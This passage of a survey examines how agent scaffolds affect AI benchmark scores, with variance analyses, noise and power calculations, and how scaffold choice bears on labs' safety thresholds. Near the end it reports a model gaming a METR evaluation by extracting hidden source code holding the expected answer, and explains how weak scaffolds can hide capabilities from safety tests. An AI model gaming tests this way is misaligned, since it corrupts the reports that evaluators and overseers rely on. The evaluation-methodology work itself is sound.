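where $L_D$ is the average response time of the slowed version, $L_O$ that of the agent's version and $L_R$ that of the original. Scores below 0 count as 0 and scores above 100 as 100. If the slowed version takes 30 milliseconds, the original 10 and the agent's version 20, the score is 50.

Three models ran in three scaffolds, with three runs of each combination on every task, 1,755 runs in all:

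| Scaffold | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 42.0 | 39.2 | 29.8 |
| OpenCode | 40.2 | 31.8 | 29.4 |
| Claude Code | 38.3 | 39.4 | 23.4 |

Averaged over the scaffolds, GLM beat DeepSeek by 12.7 points and Qwen beat DeepSeek by 9.3, both clearly significant. Averaged over the models, OpenHands led the other two scaffolds by about 3 points, with p-values of 0.13 and 0.14. OpenCode and Claude Code were level.

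Zhang, Guan and colleagues rightly say that this does not prove the scaffolds equivalent. Their p-values imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 8 points for OpenHands' lead. Averaging across models can also cancel out opposite effects, since Claude Code had the highest score with Qwen and the lowest with the other two models. None of the three models comes from Anthropic, so the experiment does not test Claude Code with a model it was built for.

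Giving the agent a new tool seemed to matter more than the choice of scaffold. Nearly half of the runs that scored zero had made correct changes that didn't speed anything up, usually because the agent had misjudged what was taking the time. When Zhang, Guan and colleagues gave Qwen in Claude Code a tool for measuring where time was spent, the average rose from 39.4 to 47.7. They ran the version with the tool only once, but the three runs without it had all scored between 37.9 and 40.2.

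### Tests with newer models

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the recent test closest to AI research. Its 36 long tasks include model training, speeding up GPU code and system optimization, with limits of 2 to 12 hours and three runs each. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7-Code each ran in Claude Code, OpenCode and their own vendor's tool, which for Opus is Claude Code. A score of 0 means no better than the starting program, and 1 is the top of the scale.

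For each model, the average of the best result on each task differed by at most 0.035 between scaffolds, and the models ranked in the same order under all three. The average over all runs varied more, rising by 0.019 for GPT-5.5 and by 0.055 for Kimi when each moved from Claude Code to its vendor's own tool. The scaffold apparently affected how reliably these models reached a good solution more than how good their best solution was. All three scaffolds are full-featured coding agents, so the experiment does not show how a plain loop would have performed.

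In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared Claude Code and OpenCode with mini-SWE-agent, a very plain scaffold that gives the model only a command line and does not shorten the history when it grows too long. They tested seven models, up to Claude Opus 5.5, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. They also repeated runs without changing anything, which most scaffold comparisons do not do.

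Opus 5.5 fixed 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hardest bugs in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On 391 easier bugs, Claude Code led the other two by about 2 points, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Across all seven models, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of the hard tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold.

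Two exceptions involved OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B, it scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the easier bugs, apparently because it did not continue replies that had reached a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hard bugs. Liu and Han also ran the DeepSeek model on 150 hard data analysis questions, which are closer to machine learning work. Claude Code came first in the first run and last in the second.

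Costs could differ far more than scores. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, without a detectable gain in accuracy. Higher spending can also distort score comparisons. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) compares Claude Code with an agent built by the benchmark's developers. It reports that Claude Code used about 1.5 times as many tokens as that agent with Opus 5 and three times as many with Opus 4.8.

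### Advantages for a vendor's own tools

*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does show a large advantage for one vendor's software, with the same Opus 4.5 that METR tested. The researchers ran six models on ten scenarios, such as building a game in stages. Opus 4.5 scored 50.8% in their own scaffold and 71.3% in Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points from OpenAI's toolkit, and Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same in every scaffold.

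Unlike METR's test, *AgencyBench* has a second language model play the user and explain which requirements the agent missed when a result falls short. This is closer to the interactive work that companies design their coding agents for, which might explain why Anthropic's software helped here but not on METR's tasks. The small gain for GPT-5.2 shows that feedback alone does not guarantee an advantage. With only ten scenarios, a few unusual results could also account for much of the 20-point gap.

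### Whether the gap shrinks as models improve

Before collecting data for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Jason Starace (2026) registered the prediction that stronger models would need less help from their scaffolds. GAIA consists of questions for a general assistant that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in ReAct and in two scaffolds that separate planning from action. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank from Anthropic's weakest model to its strongest, as predicted, but it did not shrink on the harder questions.

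The table sets these gaps beside results from two other benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Test | Weakest model | Middle model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, easier questions | 25 (Haiku 4.5) | 13 (Sonnet 4.6) | 3 (Opus 4.7) |
| GAIA, harder questions | 26 (Haiku 4.5) | 22 (Sonnet 4.6) | 28 (Opus 4.7) |
| SWE-bench Verified, open scaffolds | 16 (GPT-4o) | 20 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 4 (Opus 4 and 4.5) |
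| *EverydayBench*, Codex against Qwen Code | 19 (GPT-5.6 Luna) | | 6 (GPT-6 Sol) |

The 28-point gap for Opus excludes attempts spoiled by a fault in Anthropic's interface, and it shrinks to 14 points if those count as failures. The fault involved fetching web pages, so the excluded attempts may have been on harder questions, and the true gap is probably between the two figures. ReAct also had different web tools from the two planning scaffolds and no text editor. The planning scaffolds shared the same tools and helped Opus about equally, so the tools may explain part of the gap. Starace also left the models' extended reasoning off, which could make an explicit planning step more useful than in normal use.

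Models from other companies depended less on the scaffold. On the harder questions, the gap was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5. How much the scaffold matters therefore depends on the particular model as well as its general ability.

Guo and colleagues collected the SWE-bench figures from published results rather than running the models themselves. The gap between scaffolds is smaller for the newer models only partly because scores near the maximum leave less room for differences. The best scaffold's odds of fixing a bug were 2.3 times the worst scaffold's with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 1.3 times with Opus 4 and 4.5. The newer row mixes two models. The set of scaffolds also changed, so part of the narrowing may come from weak scaffolds dropping out.

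Guo and colleagues still found wide gaps between scaffolds with recent models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Of the 20 models with entries in at least three scaffolds, 14 had scores that varied by 10 points or more. Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in a scaffold called Meta-Harness, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's own tool and 80.2% in another scaffold. These are leaderboard entries, so developers may have tuned the best ones to the benchmark. Even so, they show that a model can score far lower in its vendor's own tool than in the best scaffold.

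*EverydayBench* (2026) tests some of the newest models on 77 everyday computer tasks, such as looking up information or preparing a plan. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 25 tasks in Codex and 10 in Qwen Code, while GPT-6 Sol completed 30 in Codex and 25 in Qwen Code. The gap between scaffolds was therefore 15 tasks for Luna and 5 for Sol. This is consistent with better models needing less help from the scaffold, but with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance.

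METR's tasks are becoming less useful for comparing scaffolds. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models it has tested have reached that range. Two scaffolds that both solve nearly every task will get similar scores, even if one would be much better on longer work.

### Task features that could reconcile the results

Scaffolds seem to matter most when they change what information the model can get. On GAIA, ReAct and the planning scaffolds had different ways of accessing the web, and on the performance tasks a measuring tool showed where time was being spent. Fixing a bug usually requires only reading files, editing them and running tests, which a model can do in several ways. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, the number of hard bugs Opus 5 fixed changed by at most one.

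The need to keep and compare many attempts may explain why the gaps on MLE-bench were so large. Most commercial agents follow a single line of work, as ReAct does, so they are more like ReAct than AIDE. Li, Yang and colleagues found indirect support for this explanation when they had a model revise Claude Code's instructions after it observed another model working on three optimization tasks. The revised instructions told the agent to save each verified improvement, try a larger change when progress stalled and restore its best version before finishing. The average score rose by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on similar ones, but did not clearly rise on other kinds of task. AIDE's code already saves every program and submits the best one, so the model does not have to.

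How hard a task is for the model probably matters too. A scaffold can change the outcome only on tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. As a model improves, easy tasks leave that range and harder ones enter it. This would explain why the gap for Anthropic's models narrowed on GAIA's easier questions but not on its harder ones. It would also mean that scaffold effects can disappear on a fixed benchmark but persist on the harder work people then give the new model.

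## How much of the variance is scaffold, model, task or chance

The measured gaps between scaffolds range from almost nothing to more than 40 points. Some of that range reflects real differences between models and tasks, and some is chance. Variance decomposition estimates how much each source contributes. In the largest such analysis of AI agents, scaffolds and models account for similar, small shares of the variation in individual results, and task difficulty accounts for far more. Machine learning engineering has no comparable set of results, but DeltaML-Bench has enough data to show how the method works.

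### A score as a sum of effects

Suppose that model $m$ attempts task $i$ in scaffold $a$, and that $r$ numbers the repeated runs. The result of one run is

$$Y_{imar} = \mu + M_m + A_a + T_i + (MA)_{ma} + (TM)_{im} + (TA)_{ia} + (TMA)_{ima} + \varepsilon_{imar}$$

- $\mu$ is the average over all models, scaffolds and tasks.
- $M_m$, $A_a$ and $T_i$ are the effects of the model, the scaffold and the task. A strong model has a positive $M_m$, and a hard task has a negative $T_i$.
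- $(MA)_{ma}$ is the model-scaffold interaction, which is what a model gains or loses in one particular scaffold beyond the two separate effects.
- $(TM)_{im}$ and $(TA)_{ia}$ are the particular strengths of a model or a scaffold on one task. Tree search might help with tuning a classifier but not with repairing a repository.
- $(TMA)_{ima}$ is the same kind of effect for one exact combination of task, model and scaffold.
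- $\varepsilon_{imar}$ is run-to-run noise, the reason that identical runs give different results.

If two scaffolds run the same model on the same tasks, $M_m$ and $T_i$ appear in both scores and cancel out of the difference. The difference then consists of the scaffold effect, the interactions that involve the scaffold, and noise. One run per combination is not enough to separate the last two terms of the formula.

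### Two models in two scaffolds

The six-hour runs on DeltaML-Bench form a complete grid of two models and two scaffolds, with four runs on each of 48 tasks. These are the success rates in percent:

| | Modular | ARG | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.5 | 30.2 | 27.35 |
| GPT-5 | 9.4 | 33.9 | 21.65 |
| Average | 16.95 | 32.05 | 24.5 |

Averaged across the two models, ARG raises the rate by 15.1 points, from 16.95 to 32.05. Averaged across scaffolds, GPT-5 scores 5.7 points lower than Claude (21.65 against 27.35). ARG raises GPT-5's rate by 24.5 points and Claude's by 5.7, so it helps GPT-5 by 18.8 points more.

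These three numbers and the overall average are enough to calculate every cell. The score for GPT-5 in ARG, for example, combines the overall average with half of the scaffold effect, half of the model effect and a quarter of the interaction: 24.5 + 7.55 − 2.85 + 4.7 = 33.9.

Claude's average lead of 5.7 points describes neither scaffold, since Claude leads by 15.1 points in Modular and trails by 3.7 in ARG.

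Moukpe and colleagues published per-task results, from which standard errors can be estimated. If the 48 tasks are a sample of research repositories, the standard error is 4.4 points for the scaffold effect, 2.8 for the model effect and 6.5 for the interaction. The interaction is nearly three times its standard error, but GPT-5's lead in ARG is only about as large as its standard error of 3.3 points.

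These four averages cannot show how much scaffolds matter in general. The scaffold accounts for 65% of the variance among them, the interaction between scaffold and model for 25% and the model for 9%, but the scaffold's share would have been close to zero if the two scaffolds had been nearly identical. If scaffold effects follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation estimated from two scaffolds has a 95% interval from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. With ten scaffolds, the interval would run from 0.7 to 1.8 times.

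### A decomposition of 30,000 runs

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used far more data. Its main source was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project by Princeton University researchers, with 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks. The benchmarks cover web navigation, customer service, programming, scientific code and the reproduction of published results. The runs include 54 models (counting one model at two reasoning settings as two) and 13 scaffolds.

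Each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark each. Comparisons across benchmarks rely on nine models that ran on all of them and two scaffolds that ran on more than one.

Each result is a pass or a fail, so Hardy and colleagues modelled the log-odds of success, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of a pass. For each benchmark they added up the same effects as in the formula above, except that the three-way interaction and run-to-run noise form a single residual, because few combinations ran more than once. A second model covers all nine benchmarks and adds terms for the benchmark. It gives these shares of the variance:

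| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 29.9% |
| Task within a benchmark | 29.7% |
| Residual, including chance | 16.8% |
| Task-scaffold interaction | 5.5% |
| Scaffold | 4.0% |
| Task-model interaction | 4.0% |
| Model | 3.2% |
| Benchmark-scaffold interaction | 3.1% |
| Benchmark-model-scaffold interaction | 1.6% |
| Benchmark-model interaction | 1.5% |
| Model-scaffold interaction | 0.8% |

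A share of 3 or 4% can still matter a great deal, because it is a share of the variation in single pass-or-fail results. On a task with a 50% chance of success, a model or scaffold one standard deviation above average raises that chance to about 69%. Averaging over many tasks reduces the effect of luck, so such an advantage becomes clearer in the overall score.

The scaffold's share is much less certain than the model's. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation between scaffolds has a 95% interval from 0.06 to 1.74, compared with 0.52 to 1.07 for models. Hardy and colleagues found that the two are about equally likely to be the larger source of variance. The result also depends on which models are in the sample, since the model term explains less variance when the models have similar ability.

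### Inter-scaffold reliability

Someone who wants to compare models needs to know whether a different scaffold would rank them the same way. Hardy and colleagues define inter-scaffold reliability for two randomly chosen scaffolds that run the same models on the same $n$ tasks:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{TM}^2/n}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{TM}^2/n + \sigma_{MA}^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}$$

Each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one kind of effect, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the residual variance. The numerator contains the differences between models that appear under both scaffolds. The denominator adds the model-scaffold interaction and the residual, which can change the order of the models from one scaffold to the other. The scaffold's own effect is left out because it raises or lowers all models equally. A value of 1 means that the differences between models are the same under both scaffolds, and a value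 near 0 means that one scaffold's results are almost useless for predicting them under another.

The estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a web navigation benchmark, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published results. The 95% intervals are wide, running from 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. The estimate for ScienceAgentBench, whose tasks include training a model to predict drug toxicity, is about 0.57.

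In published estimates, the model accounts for 11.3% of the variance in scores on CORE-Bench Hard, and the model-scaffold interaction accounts for 1.6%. On Online-Mind2Web, the model accounts for 0.9% and the interaction for 2.9%, so a model's score there depends more on how well the scaffold suits it than on how strong it is overall.

High reliability describes a whole set of models, so individual models can still be large exceptions. GPT-5.4, for example, did far worse in CORE-Agent than in Codex when Nadgir and colleagues tested it with both.

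Adding tasks cannot compensate for having too few scaffolds. In the formula, a larger $n$ shrinks the residual term but does not change $\sigma_{MA}^2$. Hardy and colleagues also calculated how reliably each benchmark ranks models when the score averages over its available scaffolds. Online-Mind2Web has a reliability of 0.148 with its current 300 tasks and would reach only 0.153 with infinitely many. It ranks fixed pairs of model and scaffold much more reliably, at 0.974.

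### The same average on different tasks

Two scaffolds can reach the same score by solving different tasks, as OpenCode and CORE-Agent did with Opus 4.5. In the formula for a single run, such scaffolds have the same $A_a$ but different $(TA)_{ia}$. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that results on individual tasks vary more with the scaffold than with the model.

In Claude's six-hour runs on DeltaML-Bench, ARG had 11 more successes than Modular overall, out of 192 runs. This was the net result of 34 more successes on 21 tasks and 23 fewer on 11 others.

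Chance would produce some of these differences because each task had only four runs per scaffold. The spread across repeated runs of the same task suggests that noise accounts for about two fifths of the variance in the differences, and the rest looks like a real interaction between task and scaffold. The published figures also contain errors. On five tasks, Claude's success rate in Modular contradicts its average improvement, and for one of them the success rate is 0% but the average improvement is 34.6%. Without those five tasks, ARG gained 31 successes on 20 tasks and lost 15 on eight.

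### Identical runs with different scores

The clearest evidence on noise comes from running the same configuration again. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. Each combination attempted the same 15 retail tasks once. The table shows the share of tasks solved:

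| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

The largest gap between scaffolds is 0.267, for GPT-4o. When Zhang, Motaali and colleagues repeated the Sonnet run in the tool-calling scaffold without changing anything, the score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, even at a temperature of zero, the least random setting. That rise of 0.133 is half the largest scaffold gap, and it came from two tasks.

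GPT-4o's gap between the tool-calling and ReAct scaffolds is also weaker evidence than it looks. The outcome differed on eight tasks, with tool-calling doing better on six and ReAct on two. Eight fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 29% of the time.

Chance matters more when we pick out the largest gap. If the results of two of 15 tasks typically change between identical runs, chance gives each score a standard deviation of roughly 7 points. The best and worst of four equally good scaffolds would then differ by about 14 points on average. ReAct came last with all three models, which is better evidence of a real effect, although if the four scaffolds were equally good, the same one would still come last with all three models about one time in 16.

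Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also calculated that the scaffold explained 2.9% of the variance in these results and the model 0.8%. They treat only the order of the two shares as informative, but even that is doubtful. With four scaffolds, three models and 180 results, chance alone could produce a share of up to about 1.7% for the scaffold and 1.1% for the model, so the model's share could be due to chance.

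Noise also affects much larger benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on it with three models and two scaffolds. A configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run they chose. Even at zero temperature, the standard deviation between runs was above 1.5 points.

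Scores vary more between runs on some tasks than on others. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports four runs of Claude Opus 4.6 on each of six scientific machine learning benchmarks. On Mars-Bench, where most of the gain came from a stronger pretrained network, the runs improved on the baseline by 44.3% to 47.6%. On PFDelta, success depended on finding an unusual reformulation of the training objective. The agent found it in two of the four runs, so the results varied much more. Comparing two scaffolds with one run each on such a task could show a large gap even if both were equally likely to find the idea.

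### How seeds and tasks reduce the error

When two scaffolds run the same model on the same $n$ tasks, with $R$ runs per task in each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + 2\sigma^2/R}{n}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation across tasks of the true gap between scaffolds, and $\sigma$ is the typical standard deviation between runs of one scaffold on one task. Adding seeds reduces only the second term, while adding tasks reduces both.

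GPT-5's six-hour results on DeltaML-Bench give a $\tau$ of about 26.3 points and a $\sigma$ of about 29.6. With these values, the formula gives:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs per scaffold | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 48 | 7.1 points |
| 48 | 4 | 192 | 4.9 points |
| 48 | 16 | 768 | 4.1 points |
| 192 | 1 | 192 | 3.6 points |
| 192 | 4 | 768 | 2.4 points |

For a total of 192 runs, running 192 tasks once each gives a smaller error than running 48 tasks four times each. With 48 tasks, the error stays at or above 3.8 points however many times each task is run, because the scaffolds might compare differently on other tasks. If the question is only which scaffold is better on these 48 tasks, the $\tau^2$ term that sets this limit drops out, and four runs per task give an error of 3.0 points.

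But new tasks take a lot of work to build, and a benchmark such as MLE-bench has a fixed set. Once a researcher has used all the tasks, they can reduce the error only by running more seeds.

Both scaffolds should run on the same tasks, because hard tasks then lower both scores and much of the variation in difficulty cancels out when the scores are compared. If ARG and Modular had each run on a separate set of 48 similar tasks, the standard error of the gap between their GPT-5 scores would have been 6.1 points instead of 4.9. Each scaffold would have needed about 77 tasks to reach the same precision. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026), which compares tool sets for coding agents, found several differences in cost that were statistically significant only when the results were paired by task.

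For a fixed set of tasks, the number of complete passes that each scaffold needs is approximately

$$R = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between complete passes and $\Delta$ is the true gap. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The cost rises quickly as the gap shrinks, since a gap half as large needs four times as many passes.

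*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates how many runs it takes to detect a gap between two versions when the standard deviation is 5 points. Each version needs 16 runs for a gap of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2 points. SWE-bench Verified is less noisy. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, which found that the benchmark needs about 9 runs for a gap of 2 points and about 36 for 1 point.

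MLE-bench Lite is noisier, partly because it has only 22 competitions. Toledo and colleagues' greedy agent had a standard error of 1.5 points over 20 seeds, which implies a standard deviation of about 6.7 points between passes. With that much noise, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 7 passes per scaffold, and detecting a 5-point gap takes 28. With three passes, the minimum that MLE-bench's maintainers recommend, only gaps of about 15 points or more are likely to be detected reliably. Detecting a gain of 1.5 points, like the one Toledo and colleagues found from Monte Carlo tree search, would take more than 300 passes per scaffold.

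### Crossed data for machine learning engineering

A decomposition like Hardy and colleagues' needs crossed data, in which several models each run in several scaffolds on the same tasks. Repeated runs are also necessary to separate chance from the three-way interaction. Their data include no results from MLE-bench, FML-bench or DeltaML-Bench, and the published experiments on machine learning engineering each lack part of what a full decomposition requires:

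| Benchmark | Models and scaffolds | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench, original experiment | Six of 12 combinations | Only GPT-4o ran in all three scaffolds |
| MLE-bench, MARS reruns | Two models in three scaffolds | Enough models and scaffolds to estimate their variance |
| FML-bench, 18-task version | One model in six agents | Any variation in the model |
| DeltaML-Bench | Two models in two scaffolds | Enough models and scaffolds to estimate their variance |
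| TimeSeriesGym | One model in two scaffolds | Any variation in the model |
| ML-Dev-Bench | Four of six combinations | Repeated runs and a complete grid |

The MLE-bench runs that Audran-Reiss and colleagues collected come closest, since they cover six models. But their two scaffolds differ mainly in search policy, so they cover only a narrow part of the range of scaffolds.

A broader experiment could use about 15% of the GPU-hours that Audran-Reiss and colleagues used. Testing each of five models in each of five scaffolds, with three seeds on each of the 22 Lite competitions, would take 39,600 GPU-hours if each attempt ran for 24 hours on one GPU.

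## How the choice of scaffold shapes published claims

Most published scores come from one model in one scaffold. Such a score may be used to compare models in a fixed scaffold, to estimate what a model can do in the best scaffold found so far, or to describe a product as its users get it. A score can be suitable for one of these purposes but not for another.

### Three questions that a score can answer

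A fixed scaffold is the natural choice for ranking models because it gives every model the same tools, prompts and limits. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects figures in which six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard scaffold on SWE-bench Pro, a set of long software tasks. But the ranking may hold only in that scaffold. The two Qwen3 models swapped places on MLE-Dojo when the scaffold changed. A scaffold that developers tuned with one company's models can also unintentionally favour those models.

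The best available scaffold matters more for questions about what a model makes possible, such as whether it could automate research, because failure in a plain loop is weak evidence that a model can't do something. But researchers can always keep looking for a better scaffold, so the answer depends on how much effort went into the search.

A long search can also overfit. Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good scaffolds on MLE-bench Lite, with one pass each. If scores vary between passes by a standard deviation of 6.7 points, as Toledo and colleagues' results imply, the highest of the ten scores will be about 10 points too high on average, or about 6 points with three passes each. Choosing the scaffold on other tasks avoids this, and Chan and colleagues set aside seven extra competitions for developing agents.

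METR calculated a more extreme best case by taking, for every task in its suite, the result of whichever agent had done best on that task. This imaginary agent had a time horizon of about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model under evaluation. METR warned that the method picks the luckiest agent on each task after the fact, and doubted that anyone could build an agent that did nearly as well with one attempt per task.

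Buyers need a product score, which is also the easiest of the three to measure reliably. Hardy and colleagues found that benchmarks rank fixed pairs of model and scaffold with a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994, but rank the underlying models with a reliability of 0.148 to 0.841.

Readers cannot credit a product score to the model alone. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that tasks on Mind2Web, a web navigation benchmark, finish 1.9 times faster than before. OpenAI had updated its Codex scaffold at the same time, so the figure combines both changes. If the new scaffold alone made tasks 1.3 times faster, the model would account for a factor of about 1.5, but if the scaffold made them 1.7 times faster, the model's factor would be only about 1.1.

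### From "o1-preview with AIDE" to a model's name

In the abstract of the MLE-bench paper, Chan and colleagues credit their best result to a "setup" of "OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE scaffolding". Later they name only the model, writing that o1-preview "achieves an average of 7 gold medals", two more than a person needs to become a Kaggle Grandmaster. The surrounding passage compares models that all use AIDE, so the ranking is fair, but the medal count reflects both o1-preview and AIDE.

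Agent developers, by contrast, emphasize the scaffold over the model. The leaderboard lists the agent first and its model second, and the developer of Orze titled its submission "#1 on Lite" without naming a model. Readers often can't inspect these scaffolds. In an early-2026 version of the table in OpenAI's repository, 12 of the 20 entries from outside developers had no public source code, and one of them, Neo, didn't name its model either. All 20 came with grading reports, which let others check the score but not how the agent reached it.

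Laboratories usually name only the model when they report a score, so comparisons with rivals mix scaffolds. Google took rivals' scores from their own reports for its 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview model card, and noted that the SWE-bench figures came from "different scaffolding and infrastructure". Readers can easily miss such a note, and the scaffold can have a large effect on the score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in the standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. A rival model that scored 50% in its own scaffold would rank above or below Opus depending on which Opus score the rival's developer cited.

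### What the laboratories' safety reports disclose

Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that MLE-bench could serve the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three policies cover the risk that AI could automate AI research, but the companies now assess that risk differently.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes five tests of what the company calls AI self-improvement:

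| Test | What the agent must do | Resources stated |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs in OpenAI's own experiments | None |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | Development tools and tests |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a target in less time | One H100 |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an open model's score on a benchmark | One H100, five hours, internet access |
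| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 Kaggle-style problems | Up to three test scores per problem |

OpenAI does not name the scaffold in its descriptions of these tests. For one set of cybersecurity tests in the same card, though, it specifies the standard Codex scaffold, the reasoning setting, web access and a limit of 64 subagents.

MLE-Bench Revised is also a different test from the original. Agents may see their score on the hidden test data up to three times, which the original checker does not allow. OpenAI now ranks each model's solutions against a set of strong solutions instead of against human entrants. It produces the strong solutions with a scaffold that uses extra computation, while the models being scored work without that scaffold. Improving the scaffold used for the strong solutions would lower every model's score. Results on this version therefore can't be compared with those on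 the public leaderboard.

At least one of the five tests bears on a safety threshold. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test, below OpenAI's "indicative threshold" for High capability, the level below Critical. That score corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs, so each additional bug would add 2.4 points. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, separates the tests used to assess the High level from those that are only informational. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

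The version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the company's card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its judgement partly on its conclusion that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed.

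Comparing Opus 5 with Fable 5 avoids a sharp cut-off, but the scaffold can still affect the result. If the scaffold used in the tests suited Fable 5 better, Opus 5 would look weaker than it is. Anthropic also considers evidence other than benchmark scores. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

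Google DeepMind has kept explicit thresholds for machine learning research and development, called "critical capability levels", in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). It publishes its test results separately, in safety reports and model cards. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists this kind of research as one of four domains where severe risk is most likely to arise.

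### How a weak scaffold can hide a capability

Suppose a safety policy required stronger safeguards for any model with a medal rate of at least 50% on MLE-bench. In Chen and colleagues' reruns, Gemini 3 Pro scored below that threshold with AIDE (32.4%) and AIRA-dojo (37.8%) but above it with MARS (56.0%). An evaluator who used only AIDE would have concluded that the model did not need the stronger safeguards, and anyone with MARS could then have obtained the capability that those safeguards were meant to protect against.

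Passing such a test without cheating is therefore stronger evidence than failing it, because a pass shows that the model has the capability in at least one scaffold, while a failure may be due to weak elicitation.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025 shows how an evaluator can guard against this. Besides trying Codex and another alternative scaffold, METR took several precautions:

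- It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget so far, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million.
- It read failed runs to find faults in the test. Some tasks were ambiguous or assumed tools that the agent did not have. Without seven such tasks, the estimated time horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes.
- It obtained a statement from OpenAI that the company had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this.
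- It left a margin for error. METR projected an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026, and considered anything below 20 hours too low for the catastrophic risks it was studying.

The margin is the most useful of these precautions because it does not require the evaluator to have found the best scaffold. But a scaffold that increased the projected time horizon by 50% would have used up the entire margin.

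Specification gaming can cause the opposite error and make a model seem too capable. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. METR believes the scaffold's prompts can influence how often a model cheats, so changing the scaffold may raise a score by encouraging cheating rather than by revealing ability. OpenAI had supplied outside testers with a guide to setting up Codex, which may make it easier to check results in a second scaffold.

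### Proposals for disclosure

When Chan and colleagues introduced MLE-bench, they asked developers to report the model, scaffold, internet access, hardware, running time, any Kaggle solutions in the agent's prompts, and other important departures from their own set-up. OpenAI's repository also asks developers to run at least three seeds, report the mean with its standard error, and give separate scores for low, medium and high complexity tasks. Developers may depart from the standard running time and hardware if they report the change.

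These rules cover the conditions of a run better than they cover the scaffold itself. A developer can follow most of them by reporting the agent's name and hardware, without explaining how the agent chooses its final program.

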